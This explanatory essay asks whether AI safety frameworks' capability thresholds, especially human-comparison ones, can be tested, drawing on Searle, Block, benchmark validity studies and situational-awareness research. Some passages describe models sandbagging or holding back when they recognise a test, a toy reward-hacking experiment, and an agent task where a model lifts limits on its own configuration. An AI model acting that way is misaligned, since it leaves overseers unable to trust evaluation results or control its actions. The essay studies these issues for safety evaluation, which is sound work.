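# Can capability thresholds based on human-level understanding be tested?

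## What capability thresholds are and how they refer to human ability

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which set out the protective measures that particular abilities in a system would require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first one in September 2023, and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. A capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a framework requires further action, such as tighter security against theft of the model or a halt to its development. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine.

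Several of these thresholds describe a system by comparing it with people. Some compare it with a researcher the company might hire, and others concern its awareness of its own situation. Such comparisons convey what the company is worried about, but they do not specify which test result would show that a system has reached the level. A threshold is testable if competent evaluators with the same evidence would agree on whether a system has reached it.

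Capability thresholds also have some legal weight. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

### From threat scenario to safeguard

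OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI uses "self-improvement" to mean a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. In each area, OpenAI sets a High threshold and a Critical one. The High threshold for self-improvement can serve as an example of how a framework works.

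A capability threshold starts from a threat scenario, a causal path by which a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the self-improvement scenario, AI systems do much of the work of AI research. New capabilities and risks may then emerge faster than the company's staff can find and contain them, and people may eventually lose control of the system.

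A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what the same researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI deliberately set this level well short of the worst danger. It reasons that research may be starting to accelerate by then, and that work on the costly safeguards for the Critical level has to be well advanced before they are needed.

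A capability evaluation tests what a system can do under stated conditions. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. These tests measure proxies, which are quantities that stand in for the capability named in the threshold. For each proxy, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score which signals that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Suppose the proxy is the share of a set of programming jobs that the model completes. Whether a high share means that every researcher has gained the equivalent of a capable assistant is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what evaluators take it to measure. Programming jobs in a test come with a clear specification and a way to check the answer, but much of what a mid-career engineer does for a research team has neither. A test can also become saturated, which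 means that models score so high that it no longer separates them.

Results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing time that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI's policy is to test at the highest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and with the best available scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps). The company still regards a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation techniques keep improving after the test. It can add what it calls deep dives, which may be laboratory studies, assessments by outside evaluators, or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

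A determination is a developer's formal decision that a model has or has not reached a threshold, and it does not depend on test scores alone. At OpenAI, staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for further investigation. OpenAI expects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" at this stage, and its leadership may accept or reject the panel's recommendation. Two companies whose models have identical test scores could therefore make different determinations while each follows its own rules.

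The last link is the safeguard. If OpenAI determines that a model has reached High for self-improvement, it must have security controls that meet a specified standard. This requirement is fairly light compared with those in the biological and cyber areas, where High also requires safeguards against misuse before the company may release the model. For Critical, OpenAI has committed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards adequate to that level. A mistaken finding of High would therefore lead to some security work that the company would probably want to do anyway, whereas a mistaken finding of Critical could force it to stop developing a model. If OpenAI instead fails to recognize that a system has reached a threshold, a dangerous system is left without the protection that the framework exists to provide.

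### The wording of the thresholds

AI R&D-4, the threshold that compared models most plainly with a person, is no longer in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, May 2025) defined it as the point at which a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". The threshold above it, AI R&D-5, was for models that could bring about a "dramatic acceleration" of effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic was still applying AI R&D-4 in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out with confidence now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

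The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and no longer refers to an entry-level researcher. It has a single threshold for automated research, which Anthropic will consider met on either of two grounds. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five of what the humans cost. This is a much higher bar, because a system might do everything a new recruit does and still be far from able to replace the whole staff, which includes the people who decide what is worth working on.

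The other ground is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Progress must run, or Anthropic must expect it to run, at double the rate the company would otherwise expect. The rate must also be double the fastest seen over at least three generations of models in the period before AI contributed much to the research. In Anthropic's illustration, baseline progress multiplies computing power by 3 and algorithmic efficiency by 3 in a year, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two years' progress into one, so effective scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. It must also be plausible that the automation of research explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to, say, a larger staff or more computing power.

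Anthropic has worded this threshold three ways in under five months, and admits in the change log that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0, of February 2026, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic rewrote it in April to make clear that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, since doubling researchers' output need not double progress. The July revision addressed a case in which next year's growth in effective scale would fall from 9 times to 3 times without AI tools, but stays at 9 with them. The tools have then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world that lacks them, because growing 9 times is the same as growing 3 times twice over (3 × 3 = 9), but the observed rate is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would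 not count, because it wants to catch the onset of runaway improvement, and a steady rate gives no particular reason to expect a faster one.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a similar structure. OpenAI describes it as fully automated AI research and gives two indicators, either of which is enough to meet it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a "generational model improvement", such as the step from its model o1 to its model o3, in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's threshold is five times the earlier pace of progress, while Anthropic's is twice. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, a fivefold pace held for a full year would multiply effective scale by 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000, compared with 81 for a doubled pace. A post on the forum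 LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, complains that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and offers no way to compare one release with another. The complaint looks right about the lagging indicator, because the example of o1 and o3 conveys a rough size but does not let an evaluator determine whether a later pair of models is a generation apart.

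This wording may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was already in progress, prompted by models that were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. No new version seems to have come out by early October 2026, so the April 2025 text still stands. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which covers loss of control among other risks, but it deals with legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as remaining "the foundation".

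Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a threshold for a state of mind. Its framework sets "critical capability levels", and one group of them concerns misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. That group includes levels of instrumental reasoning, which depend on whether a model has enough situational awareness and enough skill at acting unnoticed to undermine human control. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added a further tier, "tracked capability levels", in certain domains.

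Microsoft's framework covers advanced autonomy, including AI research, and grades models as low, medium, high or critical. The autonomy grade depends mainly on how much human labour a model can take over unaided. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds; as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it values their "flexibility" while the understanding of risk assessment is still "nascent and evolving". This flexibility makes the thresholds harder to test, because two evaluators could interpret the same result differently.

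Some thresholds outside AI research now also compare models with human workers. Most thresholds for biological weapons mention people as the users whom a model might help, typically novices with some technical training. Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons instead concerns whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

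These thresholds fall into four kinds, according to what each one compares.

| Kind | Thresholds | What evaluators would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A mental property | Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels | What the model can work out about its circumstances, and what it could do with that knowledge |
| Equivalence to a human worker | Anthropic, version 2.2: an entry-level researcher (superseded). Anthropic, version 3.4: the entire research staff; a leading weapons specialist. OpenAI: a mid-career engineer for every researcher (High); a superhuman research scientist (Critical) | Whether the model can do the job, including the parts that no one has written down |
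| A quantity of human labour | Microsoft's autonomy levels. Anthropic, version 2.2: software tasks of two to eight hours (superseded) | How long the tasks take a person, and how reliably the model completes them |
| An effect on the pace of research | Anthropic, version 3.4: twice the earlier rate. OpenAI, Critical: five times the 2024 rate | How fast progress is, against which baseline, and how much of the change is due to AI |

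This sorting is imperfect. OpenAI's High level refers to an engineer, but it compares effects on the researchers, and the best evidence for those would come from the company's own output rather than a test of the model. This applies more strongly to thresholds on the pace of research, because pace is a property of a company or a whole field. A change in pace can be seen only after a model has been in use for some time, which is why OpenAI calls its version a lagging indicator. A test before release can support a forecast of the effect, and Anthropic's wording allows for this by including acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it observes.

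None of these thresholds uses the phrase "human-level understanding" or requires an evaluator to decide whether a system understands something as a person does. Even the instrumental reasoning levels concern what a model can find out and do. OpenAI is more cautious about such properties. It lists sandbagging, a model's ability and tendency to perform differently under evaluation than in real conditions, among its "research categories", which have no thresholds. OpenAI put some capabilities in these categories because it does not think it can yet measure them rigorously, and others because they do no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards.

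### Showing that a level is reached, and ruling it out

A test may be good at showing that a system has reached a capability threshold but bad at showing that it has not, or the reverse. Ruling out a threshold means showing, with stated confidence, that a model is below it. A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the evaluators failed to bring it out.

Whether it is harder to show that a model has reached a threshold or that it has not depends on how the threshold is worded. For a threshold such as "can help a novice make a known weapon", a single well-run trial in which novices succeed because of the model would be nearly enough to show that the model has reached it, but no number of failed trials can fully rule out success by some other method. For a threshold such as "fully automate the work of a researcher", evaluators would have to cover the whole job to show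 that a model has reached it. To show that it has not, they need to find only one essential part of the job that the model cannot do, provided that better elicitation would not change the result. The words "fully" and "entire" in Anthropic's thresholds therefore make a negative finding easier to support than the general difficulty of proving a capability absent would suggest, at least while models have some conspicuous weakness.

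Testing directly whether a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher is laborious, so version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named an easier checkpoint, the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours without help. Any system able to do the researcher's whole job could surely do those tasks, so a model that fails them is below the threshold, if the elicitation was good. A model that passes may be just past the checkpoint or far beyond it, so Anthropic planned to begin testing for the full threshold at that point. A checkpoint of this sort is easy to run and fairly convincing while models are weak, but it can't rule anything out once they pass.

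Frameworks differ in how they treat inconclusive evidence. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it, so doubt led to more protection. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two grounds applies, which requires a positive finding. OpenAI's rule falls between these. When automated tests stay under their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that the model lacks the capability. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that test results are a lower bound, because a lower bound alone cannot show that a model is below a threshold. The group also needs an argument that the gap between the score and the threshold is larger than any plausible gain from better elicitation.

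Developers treat the two findings differently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It was not until 1 September that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met that level. The European code also requires at least one of the risk tiers a company defines to be one that its model has not reached, and a company can hardly comply without some way of showing that the model has not reached it.

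Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is harder if the model can recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it is part of situational awareness. Such a model might hold back, and its low score would then be poor evidence that it is below the threshold. High scores are less affected, because a model cannot easily fake success at a task that someone checks.

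Opinions differ on how far tests can answer either question. Some hold that behaviour never proves understanding, so no test could establish that a model had crossed a threshold defined by a mental property. Others reply that situational awareness amounts to a set of tasks, which evaluators can score like any others. Another objection is that tests can reveal a capability but cannot show that one is absent. Critics of human comparisons would replace them with fixed numbers. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes halting development when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. Time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50%, so it still depends on data from people. Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text (lower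 is better), needs no human comparison, but it is much further from anything that a threat scenario describes. There is also doubt about whether "human-level" names a quantity, since it has no value until someone supplies a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

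## The objection that behaviour cannot prove understanding

A capability evaluation records behaviour, such as the answers a model gives or the programs it writes. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that no amount of such evidence could prove that a system understands anything.

The best-known version of the objection is that a system could give the right answer every time and still understand nothing. Another version is that right answers in a test may not predict right answers elsewhere. Only the second version applies to the published thresholds, because they don't use the word "understanding".

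### Right answers without understanding

*Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), argued against what he called "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this detail isn't in the story.

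Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another by their shapes alone. The rules also tell him which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call what he passes back the answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. He also answers questions about stories in English, equally well. The argument then runs as follows:

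1. In the Chinese case, Searle has everything the computer has: the input, the program and the right output.
2. He does not understand a word of the Chinese stories.
3. So the right program with the right input and output is not enough for understanding, and a computer that has nothing more does not understand the stories either.

Searle argues that a program handles symbols only by their form, so nothing in it connects the symbol for a hamburger with hamburgers. In his view, adding a camera and motors would not help, because the man in the room would just receive more symbols he could not interpret.

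The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then lie entirely within him, and he would still not understand Chinese. This answer is weaker than Searle makes it sound, because it assumes that nothing inside a man can understand Chinese unless the man himself does, which is what his opponents deny. They could fairly accuse him of begging the question, as he accuses them.

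Another reply, which matters more to evaluators, is that we know other people understand things only from how they behave, so a computer that behaves equally well should get the same credit. Searle responds that his subject is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That is a reasonable defence of a thesis about the nature of understanding, but it doesn't help evaluators, who need to know how anyone could tell whether a system understands.

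Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against defining intelligence by behaviour. Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thought this test depended too much on the judge. For example, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that could imitate a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore built a stronger definition on his opponents' behalf, in which intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that no judge happens to make.

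He then described a machine that meets this definition:

1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. Programmers list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
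3. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent.

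No one could build the full machine. Block roughly estimates that if there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition has to hold in every possible case, so a merely conceivable machine can refute it. This is a good answer for definitions, but evaluators deal with machines that exist. If a real model replies sensibly to a wide range of questions that nobody has asked before, it cannot be looking up whole conversations. It might still rely on something cruder than thought. Block suggests that a smaller store of conversations, plus a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's, might match the performance of most people.

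Block's conclusion is also narrower than Searle's. Searle holds that running a program is never sufficient for understanding, whereas Block thinks that some symbol-processing systems would be intelligent if the causal relations among their internal states were like those among ours. He also warns against dismissing Martians merely because their minds work differently. On his view, inspecting a system's processing could in principle show that it is intelligent, but the only criterion he gives is a certain "richness".

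If either argument is sound, behaviour cannot prove understanding, but it could still be evidence of it. Searle grants that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person over a wide enough range and we knew nothing more about it.

### Exams for people and exams for models

Language models have turned this into a dispute about actual systems. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey that asked 480 researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense"; 51% said yes and 49% said no. Those who say models understand point to the models' scores on tests of comprehension and reasoning, which often equal or exceed human scores. Their opponents say that models have learned the form of language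 without its meaning. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle.

Mitchell and Krakauer associate human understanding with concepts, meaning compact mental models of cause and effect that let people draw reliable conclusions about new cases from little data. They concede that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework based on questions, answers and explanations, which users can fill in differently for different purposes. Two evaluators could therefore adopt the framework and still disagree about whether a model understands something.

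Mitchell and Krakauer's most useful example concerns an early language model called BERT. In one test, each question gave an argument and two statements, and the model had to choose the statement consistent with the argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT scored almost as well as people. Researchers then found that the presence of words such as "not" helped predict the right answer, whatever the argument was about. When they altered the questions to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly chance.

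BERT did well on the original test but not on a slightly different one, and the researchers discovered this by looking at more behaviour, without relying on any view about inner states. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that much larger models may exploit clues too subtle for anyone to notice, perhaps in every test that people devise. If the suspicion covers every test, no test could refute it. They also ask whether the word "spurious" would still make sense for such clues if they gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding. For safety purposes, the word probably would not make sense.

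Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why an exam can work for people and fail for models. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. A haiku, for instance, has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. People misunderstand this rule in only a few of the countless conceivable ways. Someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will give the wrong definition and write haikus that are wrong in the same way, so one question about the definition can expose the mistake.

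H is the set of ways people might interpret a concept, including the correct one, and M is the set of ways models might interpret it. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if it is a smallest set such that any interpretation in H that gets all of them right is correct everywhere. A person who answers them all correctly has therefore understood the concept. The same inference is safe for a model if M is the same as H, or, more weakly, if M contains no interpretation that is right on the keystone and wrong elsewhere. Otherwise, a model can pass without having grasped the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

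In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write text that followed the scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. When asked whether those words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not. A person who had misunderstood the scheme would probably have explained it wrongly, and a person who had understood it would have noticed the mistake while writing. The model did neither, so its correct explanation did not predict whether it could apply the scheme.

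Mancoridis and colleagues looked for this pattern in seven models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when generating their own examples of it, and 40% of the time when editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. They also classified about 27.5% of examples wrongly (the published rate is 0.55 because it is doubled so that 1 corresponds to guessing). Requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition made the exam only modestly better at predicting later answers.

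In a further experiment, models graded their own work. After answering a standard exam question correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them and graded both those answers and versions to which it had deliberately added an error. A Claude model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered that they were third cousins, which is right because their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents, but then graded this answer as wrong. Across all the models, about 31% of the grades were wrong (0.62 on the doubled scale).

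These figures probably overstate how far the models' mistakes differ from human ones. The researchers did not give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts, and relied instead on examples of errors that people would not make. Some tasks were hard, such as constructing a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy has a prescribed probability. Many students who can define such an equilibrium would struggle to do that. Some tasks also had extra requirements, such as writing about friendship in dialogue with the word "gravity", so a model could fail for reasons that had little to do with the concept. The samples were also small. The two models that failed every game-theory generation task had at most nine each.

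The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the systems that developers assess now. Even within the study, the trend was unclear. When models judged examples they had produced themselves, OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself far less often than GPT-4o (0.03 against 0.64 on the doubled scale), but it did worse than GPT-4o in the self-grading experiment. The central argument does not depend on these rates. Anyone who gives a model an exam designed for people needs some reason to think that the exam would catch the ways the model might misunderstand.

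Test designers rarely offer enough evidence of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, or standard tests for language models, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the test measured what its designers claimed. About 78% defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared the results with a more realistic setting.

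Small details of a test can greatly affect what its scores show. Bean and colleagues point out that questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would not show that a model could solve the same problems with awkward numbers. They also note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably because the original questions were in the training data.

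The review did not cover tests that companies run privately or publish outside those conferences, so it does not show that the evaluations behind safety frameworks are equally weak. It does suggest that experts may disagree about whether a test is any good. Two reviewers coded each of 46 articles, and their agreement was only moderate, even though the questions were about a written article rather than a model's mind. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

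Some partial remedies do not require looking inside a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standard checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same ability should give related results (convergent validity), and those results should be distinguishable from the results of tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A set of mathematics tests that passed both checks would be better evidence of mathematical reasoning than any single test. But if all the tests were adapted from human exams, their results might agree because the tests share a blind spot.

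### A threshold that would never take effect

Suppose a company promised to tighten its security once a model reached human-level understanding of AI research. It would have to act only after determining that a model had reached that level, and its evaluators' evidence would be the model's behaviour. If no behaviour counted as proof of understanding, the company would never have grounds for that determination and would never have to tighten its security. The threshold would remain unmet even if the model were running most of the company's research or breaking into other companies' networks.

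How the company would test for understanding depends on which critic it believes. On Searle's view, it could announce that its model does not understand without testing anything, because no system understands merely by running a program. Evaluators who shared his view would all agree, so the threshold would be testable in the sense used here, but it would not protect anyone. On Block's view, evaluators would have to examine the model's processing. They could perhaps establish that the model was not a lookup table, but Block gives no positive account of intelligence to check it against. If the company convened a panel drawn from the researchers in Mitchell and Krakauer's survey, about half might rule out understanding on principle for any model trained only on text.

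Reversing the burden of proof would not fix the threshold. The older Anthropic rule resolved doubt in favour of more protection, so if behaviour cannot settle whether a system understands, that rule would apply the safeguard even to weak and harmless models. The threshold would take effect immediately, whereas it would never take effect if understanding had to be proved, and its timing would be unrelated to danger in both cases.

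A company could avoid both results by accepting behaviour as good evidence of understanding instead of requiring proof. This is a sensible standard, and people judge one another by it. But the evaluators would then have to agree on how much behavioural evidence is enough, which the word "understanding" does not specify. An evaluator who was satisfied by fluent explanations would conclude that a model had reached the threshold long before one who wanted to see it handle unfamiliar problems.

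### How far an appeal to harm answers the objection

The obvious reply is that harm depends on what a system does. If the man in the Chinese Room followed good enough rules for designing a weapon, the design would work whether or not he could read it. Searle does not dispute this. He says he has no objection to "weak AI", his term for the use of computers as powerful tools, and his thought experiment grants that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Block likewise grants his machine the full capacity to respond sensibly, which his opponents regard as intelligence. A threshold that specifies what a model can do, or what effect it has, would be unaffected if both philosophers were right.

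OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement and Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress are of this kind. Both companies have trouble measuring these effects, but not because of any question in the philosophy of mind. The same reply applies to situational awareness if the term refers to tasks a model can carry out.

The appeal to harm is a much weaker reply to the worry that success on a test may not carry over to new situations, because that worry is already about what the system does. A test measures what a model does in the test, but the harm would occur elsewhere, usually over a longer period and with no answer key. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that if a model scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions, statistics justifies expecting about 95% on another sample from the same exam. To predict from that score how the model will do on a different kind of task, evaluators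 need to assume that its abilities are related to one another roughly as a person's would be.

Suppose a model answers every question correctly in an examination for virologists but gives useless advice when an experiment goes wrong. A company that relied on the score would overestimate the danger and may adopt safeguards it did not need. A company could also underestimate the danger. We would not expect a person who failed simple questions about a subject to do advanced work in it, but a model's abilities may be distributed differently, so failing the simple questions is weaker evidence that a model cannot do the advanced work.

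This objection matters more the less a test resembles the harm it is meant to predict. If novices in a controlled trial can make a harmless substitute for a biological agent with a model's help but not without it, evaluators have to infer fairly little about how much the model would help a malicious novice. Short programming problems are much less like the work of a research staff, so evaluators have to infer far more from a high score on them.

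To make test scores a better guide to real work, evaluators can write new problems that cannot have been in the training data, take tasks from all parts of a job, and change details that should make no difference, as the researchers did with BERT. A score that survives many such changes gives some reason to expect similar performance outside the test, but doesn't guarantee it. People will be able to see if the model then fails at the real work, but no comparable observation could show that a model which succeeded at everything had understood none of it.

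## The reply that situational awareness can be tested as a set of tasks

Researchers who try to measure situational awareness usually set aside whether a model is conscious. They ask what a model could do only with this ability, turn the answer into tasks, and score the model on them. Evaluators then need to agree only on what the model did and how much is enough.

The second of these has proved much harder. Google DeepMind has used a set of awareness tasks to declare a model below a threshold, but it had not published a score that would count as reaching that threshold.

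### A definition in terms of behaviour

An early definition of this kind comes from Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*. On their account, a language model is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like itself.
2. It can recognise which of these stages it is in.
3. It knows that these facts apply to itself, which philosophers call self-locating knowledge.

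Berglund and colleagues explain the third condition, which is the least familiar, by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He learns some facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Pitt must take a daily medicine, he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be the man in the story. A model could likewise have learned what kind of answer scores well on safety tests but never use that knowledge, because it does not connect those tests with the question it is answering.

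Self-locating knowledge therefore makes a difference to behaviour, and an appendix to the paper restates all three conditions as behaviour that an evaluator could check. A model counts as knowing a fact if it answers "Yes" to every phrasing of the question whether that fact is true. The conditions then become:

1. For each fact in a chosen set about how developers build such models, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether it is true.
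2. Given any text from its training or its testing, the model answers "Yes" to the question whether the text comes from training if it does, and only if it does.
3. Whenever the model knows that a particular output would earn the highest reward, it produces that output.

The ability is defined so that Searle's man in the Chinese Room could meet these conditions if his rules were good enough.

Berglund and colleagues claim only that a formal version is possible, not that theirs is especially good. Some of its gaps are easy to fill. A model that answered "Yes" to everything would count as knowing every statement, including false ones, so they suggest also requiring consistency. No real model gets every phrasing right, so evaluators would also need a pass mark. Someone would also have to choose which facts to test.

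Condition 3 has a worse problem, because it doesn't distinguish what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Suppose a model works out that an automatic grader gives full marks to any answer containing a certain phrase, and answers honestly anyway. It understands its situation as well as a model that exploits the grader, but it fails the condition. A capability threshold should treat the two alike. Evaluators can reduce the problem by telling the model to get the highest score it can by any means, although a model might still decline.

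### Testing one component

Berglund and colleagues thought that untuned models of the GPT-3 generation had weak situational awareness at best, so they tested an ability it would depend on rather than situational awareness as a whole. This ability, which they call out-of-context reasoning, is using facts from training that the prompt does not repeat. A model would need it to recognise a safety test from a research paper in its training data.

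The researchers gave models further training on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description might be that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The models saw no example conversations with the chatbots used in the test. The researchers then asked how Latent AI's assistant would reply to "What's the weather like today?" The question mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so to pass, a model had to connect the company with Pangolin and Pangolin with German, and then reply in German. It also had to do this without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers imposed this condition because people who can read a model's reasoning have a chance of catching it when it plans to exploit a test.

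When the descriptions appeared in the same words each time, the models scored about 0%, no better than the 2% scored by a model with no extra training. With 300 paraphrases of each description, models began to succeed if the question named the chatbot, and had some success if it named only the company. Larger models did better.

A further experiment showed how a model might use this ability to get a higher reward. The researchers rewarded a model for film reviews, giving up to 1 point for a positive tone and a hidden bonus of 10 points for writing in German. Since the requests were in English, a model was very unlikely to find the bonus by chance. But a model that had read that Pangolin speaks German, and was answering as Pangolin, had a reason to try German. The researchers describe the result as a toy version of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did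 not intend.

The scores are now dated, but the design is still useful. Researchers can test whether knowledge from a document affects what a model does by comparing models trained on that document with models that were not. Outside evaluators can rarely make this comparison with a commercial model, since they do not control its training. The experiment also does not test self-location. A model could pass by predicting how another company's chatbot would reply, without identifying itself as that chatbot.

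### Google DeepMind's eleven tasks

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) focuses on a more practical kind of awareness, which is whether a model can make use of the setting in which it is running. The company tests this with eleven tasks from a 2025 paper by its researchers Phuong and colleagues. In each task, the model works as an agent, meaning that it can take actions on a computer as well as write text, and it often has to notice that it could give itself more freedom to act.

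In a task called "Max Tokens", the agent's settings let it write only a very small amount of text at a time, but its assignment requires a longer answer. To succeed, the agent must notice that its output is being cut short, trace the cause to its own configuration, and change the setting.

On a functional definition, it does not matter whether a model could do this as ordinary debugging, without any notion of itself, because a model that can remove limits on its own operation is a worry either way. The bigger problem is that, unless the instructions clearly allow such changes, a model might notice the limit and leave it alone because nobody had given it permission to change its settings. It would then fail out of caution, and its score would understate its ability. The same confusion of ability with inclination affects Berglund and colleagues' third condition.

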